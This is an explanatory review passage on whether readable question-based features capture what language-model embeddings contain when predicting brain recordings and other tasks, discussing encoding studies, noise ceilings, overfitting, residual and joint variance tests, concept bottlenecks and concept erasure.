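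Another objection is that LLaMA received only ten words at a time, to match the questions. Language models can use far more context, so this is a handicap, but Nastase doesn't expect it to be large. Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *SCRIBE*. They had language models rate words in stories on Binder's 65 attributes. The gains in predicting brain responses levelled off as they added context, and they settled on a window of ten words. But their features are ratings, and an embedding might benefit more from a longer passage.

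The test responses are averages over five or ten presentations of the same story. Someone hearing a story for the tenth time already knows what happens, so the average may lose responses to novelty that a context-sensitive embedding could predict. Nastase asks for results from the first presentation alone and is unsure which model would do better on it.

The five-story comparison is more clearly biased, because Singh and colleagues chose the 35 questions using the full training set and then tested how well they worked with 75 minutes of data. The choice of questions therefore drew on many more hours of recordings than the LLaMA regression had. The large percentage improvement also comes from small numbers, which Nastase reads off the graph as roughly 0.015 to 0.025.

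Nastase's most useful proposal is a control that applies the same selection to LLaMA's dimensions, keeps 35, and repeats the comparison. If those 35 dimensions also beat the full embedding in small samples, the questions' advantage comes from having few columns, not from being readable. Nastase also suggests fitting the questions and the embedding together.

Part of the review concerns how to interpret the regression weights. Rotating the 35 columns would completely change the brain maps but leave the predictions the same, if the penalty were adjusted to match, so accuracy can't show that the brain uses these particular categories. The maps also show positive weights in early visual areas for questions about texture, even though the listeners only heard the stories.

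Singh and colleagues tested the maps separately by writing new stories in which each paragraph emphasised one question and playing them to one listener. The correlation between the responses and the original weights averaged 0.16 over the whole cortex and 0.43 in the best-predicted 1% of voxels, where 8 of the 35 questions reached significance. The labels therefore have some predictive value for new stories, at least in those voxels.

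### Electrode recordings

Electrodes placed on the brain's surface record activity much faster than fMRI. Singh and colleagues used recordings from nine people who listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers asked the 35 questions about the current word, the last 1.5 seconds and the last 3 seconds, which gave 105 columns. A model that combined these columns with features of the sound spectrum roughly matched GPT-2 XL at many time lags on 166 well-predicted electrodes.

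According to Nastase, the questions alone were among the weakest models, alongside grammatical features and simple word embeddings. The sound features therefore account for much of the combined score, and the result provides little evidence about whether the answers can replace an embedding here.

Singh and colleagues had selected these questions for fMRI, which may be part of the problem. The answer to "Does the input involve planning?" can stay the same for several seconds. That suits fMRI, which measures a slow blood signal, better than electrodes, which can pick up differences between one word and the next.

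### Sparse features from a language model

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) tested sparse autoencoder features, which lie between a question list and an opaque embedding. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a dense internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. One responds to descriptions of places, for example, and another to informal talk about emotions. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so a person has to work out each one's meaning from the texts that activate it.

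Eight people heard 200 sentences three times each in a high-resolution scanner. For every voxel, the researchers selected features with the lasso, a regression that sets most weights to zero, and then refitted those features with ridge regression. They always included surprisal, a measure of how improbable the words are under a language model. The best autoencoder, with 32,000 features, predicted the responses about as well as the language model's 2,304-dimensional dense states.

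It also did better than the 29 questions of Benara and colleagues. The comparison favours the autoencoder partly because it offered thousands of candidate features for each voxel, compared with only 29 questions. The questions had also been chosen for S03 listening to continuous stories, not for separate sentences. Still, the result shows that a short list of questions can do worse than the autoencoder when the stimuli and voxels change.

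The autoencoder learns its features in five nested levels. The first 128 features alone give a rough reconstruction of the dense state, and each later level adds finer detail. Those 128 features predicted responses in the brain's language areas better than the more than 30,000 remaining features combined. In a set of 200 sentences, a feature about a narrow topic may be active only once or twice, which makes it almost useless for prediction. But Lepori and colleagues point out that every level has between 37 and 51 features active in at least 50 sentences, so rarity probably doesn't explain the whole difference. They found the same pattern in recordings of people listening to stories.

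Retrieval showed the opposite pattern, with the broadest questions doing worst. A voxel pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons and seems to respond mostly to broad properties, so a short list of broad questions loses less when predicting brain recordings than it does in retrieval.

Lepori and colleagues identified a group of voxels that respond to how hard a sentence is to process. Surprisal alone, which is one number per sentence, predicted these voxels as well as surprisal combined with a language model representation that has thousands of dimensions. Adding the representation did help substantially in voxels that respond to concrete or abstract content.

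### Does the target need only a few dimensions?

Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, measured how much of an embedding is needed to predict brain recordings. They first fit a ridge regression from the embedding to all voxels or electrodes, then decomposed the predictions to find the embedding directions that contributed most to them. They kept only the first k directions, fit a new regression and tested it on held-out recordings.

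They did this for two sets of electrode recordings and for fMRI recordings from the same public collection of stories that Benara and colleagues used. Between 1% and 3% of the embedding's dimensions were enough to recover its full score, with an average of 20 directions for the podcast. In most cases, directions learned from other participants worked nearly as well for a new person, so they don't just fit one person's noise.

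Principal components, which are chosen to capture the embedding's variance, needed hundreds of dimensions to do as well. Suppose the 20 useful directions hold 5% of an embedding's variance. A question set that reproduced exactly those directions would predict the recordings as well as the full embedding, even though its answers-to-embedding R² would be only 0.05 and its linear CKA would also be low.

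The need for hundreds of principal components is compatible with Lepori and colleagues' finding that general features account for most of the predictive accuracy, because the useful directions can lie within the space of broad features without lining up with its largest axes. A broad property such as "people are talking" might be important to the brain and still account for little of the variance in a language model's representations.

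Even if 20 directions are enough for a whole recording, different parts of it may need different readable features. In the voxel groups of Lepori and colleagues, the regression selected an average of 18 autoencoder features per voxel, but 828 different features across the language areas. Many of those features probably overlap, and a direction can be a mixture of dozens of them. The same problem arises with questions, because 35 questions can cover 20 directions only if combinations of their answers reproduce those directions.

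Nobody seems to have tested whether the 35 questions do this. One could test it by using the answers to predict only the useful directions of the embedding. A high R² for those directions and a low R² for the full embedding would be strong evidence for this explanation. Kolling and colleagues' results suggest that the coverage is incomplete, because their ratings predict some brain activity that the answers to the 35 questions do not.

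The small number of directions also depends on the recordings. Paris and Finn included a version of GPT-2 with random weights, and a small part of its embedding was again enough to recover its full score. With noisy data, a regression can detect only the strongest relationships, so 20 may be closer to the number of directions detectable in these recordings than to the number the brain uses.

### Can noise hide a difference?

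Every brain recording contains scanner noise and activity unrelated to the story, such as the listener's stray thoughts. Researchers estimate the noise ceiling by presenting the same story or sentence several times and measuring how much of the response repeats. As with human ratings, if a share ρ of a voxel's variance repeats, the maximum correlation between predicted and recorded responses is √ρ.

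Averaging repeated presentations raises this limit. If ρ is 0.10 for one presentation, the maximum correlation is 0.32. Averaging ten presentations raises ρ to 1/(1 + 0.9) = 0.53 and the maximum correlation to 0.73. Researchers would lose this gain if they followed Nastase's suggestion to test only on the first presentation.

Noise in the test recordings multiplies every model's expected correlation in a voxel by the same factor. If two models would correlate at 0.5 and 0.6 with the noise-free response, a ρ of 0.10 reduces these correlations to 0.16 and 0.19. The better model's correlation is still 20% higher, but the gap is only 0.03. Test noise therefore can't erase a real difference between the questions and LLaMA on average, but it can easily make that difference too small to detect.

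For a single voxel, 639 independent time points would give a standard error of about 0.04, and the true error is probably larger because neighbouring time points are not independent. Averaging over voxels reduces the error, but only to a limited extent, because all the voxels share the same two test stories. Benara and colleagues report standard errors below 0.001, which can't include the variation between listeners, whose scores with 674 questions range from 0.084 to 0.141. The gap of 0.005 between the questions and BERT could well be different with other stories or other people.

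Lepori and colleagues reduced this problem by using only voxels with a signal-to-noise ratio above 0.4 in their language-area analyses. When three presentations are averaged, a voxel at that threshold has a maximum explained variance of 0.16/(0.16 + 1/3) = 32%, or a correlation of 0.57. They also divided each voxel's score by its ceiling. The 29 questions scored clearly lower. This is consistent with noise hiding differences, though the change from stories to sentences could also explain the gap.

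Correcting for the ceiling also reveals activity that no model predicts well. One group of voxels responded consistently to the sentences, yet the best features reached only about 0.1 of the ceiling. If X and Y scored equally in such voxels, it would mean that both had failed to predict the activity, not that the questions had captured what the embedding contains.

The scores may not reflect language at all. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) used electrode and magnetic recordings to compare language-model features with controls such as random features and features shifted in time. The real features passed this test in none of 414 comparisons, but Lepori and colleagues found that their features beat a control with mismatched sentences. The difference may come from the recordings or from how strict the controls were. Any claim that answers predict brain recordings as well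 as embeddings do should at least show that both beat such a control.

### Do small models overfit less?

Noise in the training recordings doesn't affect all models equally. A regression with more columns has more weights to estimate, and each estimate picks up some noise. Consider a hypothetical voxel where 140 columns (35 questions with four delays) could explain 10% of the variance given unlimited data, and 1,000 embedding columns could explain 15%. For unpenalised regression with independent, normally distributed columns, the expected correlation on new data is approximately

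ρ_p / √(ρ_p + (1 − ρ_p) × p/(n − p − 1)),

where p is the number of columns, n the number of time points, and ρ_p the share those columns could explain.

| Training data | 140 question columns | 1,000 embedding columns |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes (2,250 time points) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 27,449 time points | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Unlimited | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The questions predict better than the embedding with little data and worse with more, although the embedding contains more relevant information throughout. Ridge regression reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Singh and colleagues' results show the same trend. The questions' lead shrinks from 43.4% after five stories to 12.0% with all the data, although the way they selected the questions inflates the first figure.

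The earlier study contains further evidence, because adding delayed copies multiplies the number of columns. The table shows correlations averaged over the three listeners. The LLaMA row averages all 15 model-layer combinations that Benara and colleagues tested.

| Features | Dimensions | 4 delays | 8 delays | 12 delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eng1000 | 985 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| BERT | 768 | 0.111 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
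| LLaMA models | 4,096 or 8,192 | 0.114 | 0.104 | 0.097 |

Going from 4 to 12 delays lowers the LLaMA models' score by 15%, but lowers the scores of BERT and Eng1000 by less than 5%. The drop also varies between listeners. The LLaMA average falls by 34% for S01, whose responses are the hardest to predict, by 21% for S02, and not at all for S03, whose responses are the easiest to predict. We would expect this pattern if large embeddings overfit when the signal is weak.

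It could also explain the difference Nastase noticed between listeners. LLaMA does better than the 35 questions for S03, where the signal seems strongest, and worse for S01, where it seems weakest. Three people are too few to establish the pattern, but if the explanation is right, the embedding should overtake the questions for the other listeners too, given more or cleaner recordings.

It remains unclear whether readable columns predict recordings any better than an equally small number of unreadable ones. Paris and Finn found that a few directions of an embedding often predicted held-out recordings better than the full embedding did. In Lepori and colleagues' study, the lasso kept about as many columns from the dense states as from the best autoencoder, and the two predicted equally well. Both results suggest that 35 well-chosen LLaMA dimensions would also beat the full LLaMA embedding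 in small samples. If so, the questions would owe their lead over the full embedding mainly to being few in number.

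## Joint and residual tests

The brain studies mostly scored the answers and the embedding separately. Two representations can get the same score whether they predict the same part of a recording or different parts, so separate scores don't show how much their predictions overlap. To find out what the embedding adds beyond the answers, we can subtract the part of the embedding that the answers predict and run the task on the remainder. We can also fit the task to both matrices at once.

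### Subtracting what the answers predict

The residual embedding is E = Y − XB, where XB is the prediction from the answers-to-embedding regression. For the four texts, the regression on L predicts (3, 0) for A and B and (−3, 0) for C and D. Subtracting these predictions leaves (0, 1) for A and C and (0, −1) for B and D. The residual has 10% of the embedding's variance, but it determines the person label of every text.

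| Removed | Variance left | Sport labels correct | Person labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10% | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| S | 90% | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| L and S | 0% | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Removing S leaves nine times as much variance unexplained as removing L, and none of that variance helps with the person labels. So unexplained variance measures how much is missing, but not whether it matters for a particular task.

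Neuroscientists have used this method mainly to remove simple properties from language-model embeddings. *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (2023) traces it to Toneva and colleagues, who removed the contribution of individual words to study the meaning that comes from combining them. *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (2022) predicted BERT's states from one linguistic property at a time, subtracted the predictions, and used the remainder to predict the brain responses of people listening to stories. The 2023 paper points out that subtracting the property from the brain recordings instead would make the regression harder to estimate, because recordings are noisier than embeddings.

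The regression should be fitted to items outside the test, because a long list of questions fitted to the test items could leave no residual. When Iaia and colleagues removed concreteness from embeddings of 40 nouns, they fitted the regression to about 770 other words.

A ridge penalty causes the opposite problem. With λ = 1, the regression on L predicts only half of the sport coordinate, so the remainder is (±1.5, ±1). A classifier can still predict the sport label perfectly from this remainder, even though we have supposedly removed that question.

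### Fitting both matrices to the task

Suppose readers rate how interesting they find each article in a large archive. The ratings depend on three uncorrelated properties: whether the article is about sport, whether it mentions a person, and whether it denies a claim. These contribute 9, 4 and 1 units of variance, and unpredictable variation adds 6, for a total of 20. The questions cover sport and denials, and the embedding captures sport and people.

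| Predictors | Variance explained | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 9 + 1 | 0.50 |
| Embedding | 9 + 4 | 0.65 |
| Both | 9 + 4 + 1 | 0.70 |

The unique variance of each representation is the joint R² minus the R² of the other one alone:

- embedding: 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20
- answers: 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05
- shared: 0.50 + 0.65 − 0.70 = 0.45

The shortfall on this task is 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15, which is also the difference between the two unique parts. A shortfall of zero could therefore mean that the representations contain the same relevant information, or that each has an equal amount that the other lacks. Combining them would help only in the second case.

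For unpenalised linear regression on the fitted items, the residual test gives the same number as the joint test. The residual embedding is uncorrelated with every answer, and adding it to the answers gives the same predictors as adding the original embedding. Its R² on the task is therefore the joint R² minus the answers' R², which is 0.20 here. For other families of predictors, Almudévar and Ortega call the corresponding quantity usable conditional information.

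The shared variance can be negative. Suppose a column of answers mixes the target with an equal amount of unrelated variation, and the embedding contains only that unrelated variation. The answers alone score 0.50 and the embedding alone scores 0, but together they score 1.00 because the regression can use the embedding to cancel the unrelated variation. The shared variance is then −0.50, and the embedding's unique variance is 0.50 even though it predicts nothing by itself.

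Some studies also use Shapley values to divide the shared variance among the representations. A Shapley value is a representation's average contribution over every order of adding the representations. In the example about readers, each representation gets half of the shared variance, which brings the answers to 0.275 and the embedding to 0.425. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) reports unique variance for groups of readable features, with about 22% shared, and uses Shapley values as an alternative.

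### A separate penalty for each representation

Ridge regression with a single penalty applies the same penalty to 35 questions and thousands of embedding dimensions. The embedding may need a heavy penalty to avoid fitting noise, but that penalty can also greatly shrink the questions' weights. With 2,250 time points (75 minutes of recordings) and standardised columns, a question uncorrelated with every other column keeps 96% of its unpenalised weight at λ = 100 but only 18% at λ = 10,000.

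Banded ridge regression, which the survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023) credits to Nunez-Elizalde and colleagues, gives each representation its own penalty. For a target z, it minimises

‖z − Xw_X − Yw_Y‖² + α_X‖w_X‖² + α_Y‖w_Y‖².

Dividing X by √α_X and Y by √α_Y turns this into ordinary ridge regression with a penalty of 1. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) uses this rescaling. With two sets of features and 18 possible penalties for each, it tries all 324 combinations for every voxel and chooses among them using held-out parts of the training data.

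Nastase proposed this method because Singh and colleagues' claim that their 35 questions outperform a language-model embedding rests on separate scores. A joint fit would show whether the questions predict anything that the embedding doesn't, and whether the embedding predicts anything that the questions don't. If the embedding had unique variance and the questions had almost none, it would be hard to argue that the embedding lacks something the questions supply. Nastase adds that the questions would still be useful for interpretation. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) has already run a test of this form on two layers of a language model, so the method is feasible.

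The penalties affect the result, though. In the example about readers, an extremely heavy penalty on the embedding would lower the joint R² to 0.50 and the embedding's unique variance to zero, even though the embedding still contains the information about people. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) notes that the penalty search can drop a set of features entirely, or keep one that helps on the validation data but hurts on the test data. Unique variance on new items can therefore be negative, and a value near zero may only mean there was too little data to use the extra columns.

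Another common summary is even more sensitive to the penalties. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) splits the joint R² into parts that sum to it, one per feature set. If both penalties are light and equal, and the sport column has the same variance in both matrices, this method assigns 0.275 of the 0.70 to the answers and 0.425 to the embedding. Making the answers' penalty nine times as heavy as the embedding's changes the split to about 0.095 and 0.605. The unique variances stay at 0.05 and 0.20, so they are safer to report.

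### Matching the number of columns

Nastase's other proposal, comparing the questions with 35 selected embedding dimensions, is a matched-size control. It isn't obvious which dimensions to select, because the embedding's axes are arbitrary. In the four-text example, the second coordinate of Y alone correctly classifies all four texts by whether they mention a person. After a 45-degree rotation, the best threshold on either coordinate classifies only three correctly. Question S would then seem better than any single embedding dimension, but only because of the choice of axes.

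*Reason to Play* (2026) avoids this by reducing every model to the same number of principal components. These don't depend on the original axes, but they favour high-variance directions. The top component of the four texts is the sport coordinate, which gets two of the four person labels right. Paris and Finn avoid both problems by fitting their directions to the recordings. However, this gives the embedding more flexibility than the questions, which can only be chosen from a list. It would be reasonable to report both selected coordinates and fitted directions, since selected coordinates probably understate what 35 dimensions can do and fitted directions give the embedding an advantage.

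Random features are a weaker control. The study of sparse autoencoders compares its semantic features with random sets that have either the same number of features or the same total variance. Beating both would show that the semantic features are better than arbitrary ones, but not that they are better than the best unreadable set of the same size.

### Embeddings with a readable part and a remainder

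Some systems build the division into the embedding. Opitz and Frank (2022), in *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, retrained the last two layers of a sentence encoder so that 15 groups of 16 dimensions each tracked one aspect of meaning, such as negation or quantity. The remaining 144 of the 384 dimensions formed a residual. One training objective pushed each group's similarities toward a score computed from graphs of the sentences' meaning, and a second kept the overall similarities close to those of the original encoder.

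The new embedding scored 83.7 on the STS Benchmark, compared with 83.1 for the original, so the readable structure did not lower the score. Without the goal of staying close to the original, the score fell to 51.7. The residual alone scored 83.3, while the best readable group scored 75.1.

That doesn't mean the readable groups contribute almost nothing, or that the residual contains only information they lack. Nothing in the training discourages overlap between the two, and the residual's similarities correlate at 0.993 with those of the whole embedding. A proper residual test would subtract the best prediction made using the readable groups.

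On pairs of arguments, the residual's correlation with human ratings was 0.26, compared with 0.61 for the predicate group (roughly, who does what). Opitz and Frank conclude that people judge arguments differently from ordinary sentences, but the evidence may be thin. All 16 correlations they report between the parts and the whole on this dataset are multiples of 1/60, as they would be if each came from ranking just nine values. With nine values, a correlation of 0.26 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.8.

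Concept bottleneck models have a similar structure. They predict named concepts, such as whether an animal has stripes, from an input, and then predict a label from the concepts alone. When the concepts leave out something important, a residual channel can pass extra unlabelled numbers to the final classifier. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) by deleting most of the concepts from two image collections. The table shows the percentage of labels predicted correctly.

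| Predictors | Animals, 9 of 85 concepts | Birds, 22 of 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted concepts | 68.2 | 47.9 |
| Predicted concepts and residual channel | 91.8 | 68.2 |
| Black-box network | 92.5 | 64.8 |
| True concepts, linear classifier | 76.2 | 84.9 |

When no concepts are deleted, the model with a residual channel is less than one point more accurate than the closest model without one. The channel's large gains in the table therefore seem to come from making up for deleted concepts, but the last row suggests that errors in predicting the concepts also matter. For animals, replacing predicted concepts with true ones closes about a third of the gap to the black-box network. For birds, 22 true concepts beat the black-box network by 20 points, so errors in the answers account for the whole gap. The true concepts have an unfair advantage, at least for animals, because the labels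 describe whole classes rather than individual photographs. Still, a large gain from a residual channel doesn't prove that the list of concepts is too short.

The model can also rely on the channel for predictions it could make from the concepts. When Marcou and colleagues enlarged the channel from 20 to 500 dimensions, correcting the concepts by hand hardly changed the model's accuracy. They fixed this by adding a training goal that rewarded correct labels after such corrections.

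Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on its side channel. They replace the channel's contents with values that don't depend on the input and count how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the channel, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient. The gain in accuracy from adding a channel is a joint test, and it doesn't measure how much a trained model uses the channel.

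Sometimes a residual channel helps only because the final classifier is too simple. For example, a linear classifier on two answers, L and S, can't predict whether they are the same. A channel that supplies their product raises its accuracy from 50% to 100% without adding any information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) warns that missing concepts and an unsuitable classifier produce the same symptoms. To separate these causes, one can give the answers-only model a more flexible classifier before measuring what the embedding adds.

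### Completeness scores

Completeness scores measure how much of a network's accuracy a set of concepts can recover. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define the score as

(accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance).

To compute the accuracy from the concepts, they train a small network to map the concept scores back into one layer of the original network, whose later layers then make the prediction. For a film-review classifier with an accuracy of about 0.90, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. If chance is 0.50, the concepts alone reach an accuracy of about 0.89. These concepts were directions that an algorithm found in the network, and people could interpret them only by looking at typical examples.

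For one yes/no concept and a two-way prediction, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a formula for the accuracy that needs no training. Code the predictions as 1 and −1, average them separately over the items with a yes and those with a no, and call the absolute values m₁ and m₀. If a share p of the items gets a yes, the accuracy is

½ + ½(p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

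For the person labels, S gives averages of 1 and −1, with an accuracy of 1.00. L gives averages of 0, with an accuracy of 0.50. S therefore has a completeness score of 1 and L has a score of 0, although S explains only 10% of the embedding's variance and L explains 90%.

Completeness is measured for a whole set of concepts and can change abruptly when one is removed. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, the label depends on whether an odd number of independent concepts are present. The full set has a completeness of 1, but leaving out any one concept reduces it to 0. When a concept is repeated, however, leaving out one copy does not change completeness. Yeh and colleagues therefore use Shapley values to divide the credit among concepts, which would split it equally between two identical questions.

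### Wrong answers and hidden traces

Errors in the answers make the remainder look more important than it is. In the earlier case of a large collection with one answer in ten wrong at random, the regression on L predicts a sport coordinate of 2.4 after a yes and −2.4 after a no. For sport texts, whose real coordinate is 3, the remainder is 0.6 when the answer is correct and 5.4 when it is wrong. For finance texts, the remainders are −0.6 and −5.4, respectively.

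The sign of the remainder therefore gives the sport label of every text, even though we asked about sport and removed the answers. From a residual test, we would conclude that the questions miss sport, when the problem is the error rate. The errors also affect the joint test, which gives the embedding a unique variance of 0.36 when the target is sport. Iaia and colleagues' study has a mild form of this problem, because the concreteness ratings they removed came from an automatic method and correlated at 0.86 with their participants' ratings. If an embedding represented the participants' ratings exactly, about a quarter of that variance (1 − 0.86²) would remain after the removal. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates how reliable each concept label from a language model is and uses the estimates in training, which might also help here.

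The remainder also contains nonlinear information about the answers, although it has no linear correlation with them. A value of ±0.6 means the answer was correct, and ±5.4 means it was wrong. A flexible classifier could combine size and sign to recover every answer, including the wrong ones.

Linear concept erasure is an alternative to subtraction. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, describe the standard method, LEACE, which changes an embedding as little as possible while giving the items with a yes and those with a no the same average vector. If the embedding's covariance matrix Σ is invertible, LEACE replaces each row y with

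y − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{−1/2} (y − μ),

where μ is the mean row and P projects onto the direction that covaries with the answer after Σ^{−1/2} has equalised the variances. In the example with wrong answers, LEACE removes the entire sport coordinate, so no trace of sport remains. But it can remove as many dimensions as there are questions. Applied to thousands of varied questions and a 768-dimensional embedding, it could easily leave nothing to test.

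LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors on the data used for fitting, and it can fail within groups. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays in which 88% of the images with a chest tube and 11% of those without one show a collapsed lung. After they used LEACE to remove information about the tube, classifiers could still detect it among images with the same diagnosis. They prove that if a linear classifier can still predict the diagnosis from the embedding, some linear trace of the tube must remain within at least one diagnosis. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also finds that low linear leakage overall doesn't generally mean low leakage within task classes. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) can remove nonlinear traces too, but it makes the concept harder to recover only by keeping fewer dimensions, which risks deleting the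 information that a residual test looks for. Before interpreting any remainder, it is worth checking on new items whether a nonlinear classifier can recover the answers from it, overall and within each task label.

A remainder that passes these checks can suggest new questions. *AnyBottle* (2026) does something similar for concept bottlenecks, comparing the bottleneck with a black-box model and repeatedly adding the concept that best explains the bottleneck's failures where the two disagree. For the four texts, removing L leaves A and C at one end of the remainder and B and D at the other. A language model that read both pairs might well propose "Does it mention a person?". In the example with wrong answers, however, the texts with the most extreme remainders are the ones with errors, so checking their existing answers should come before writing another question.
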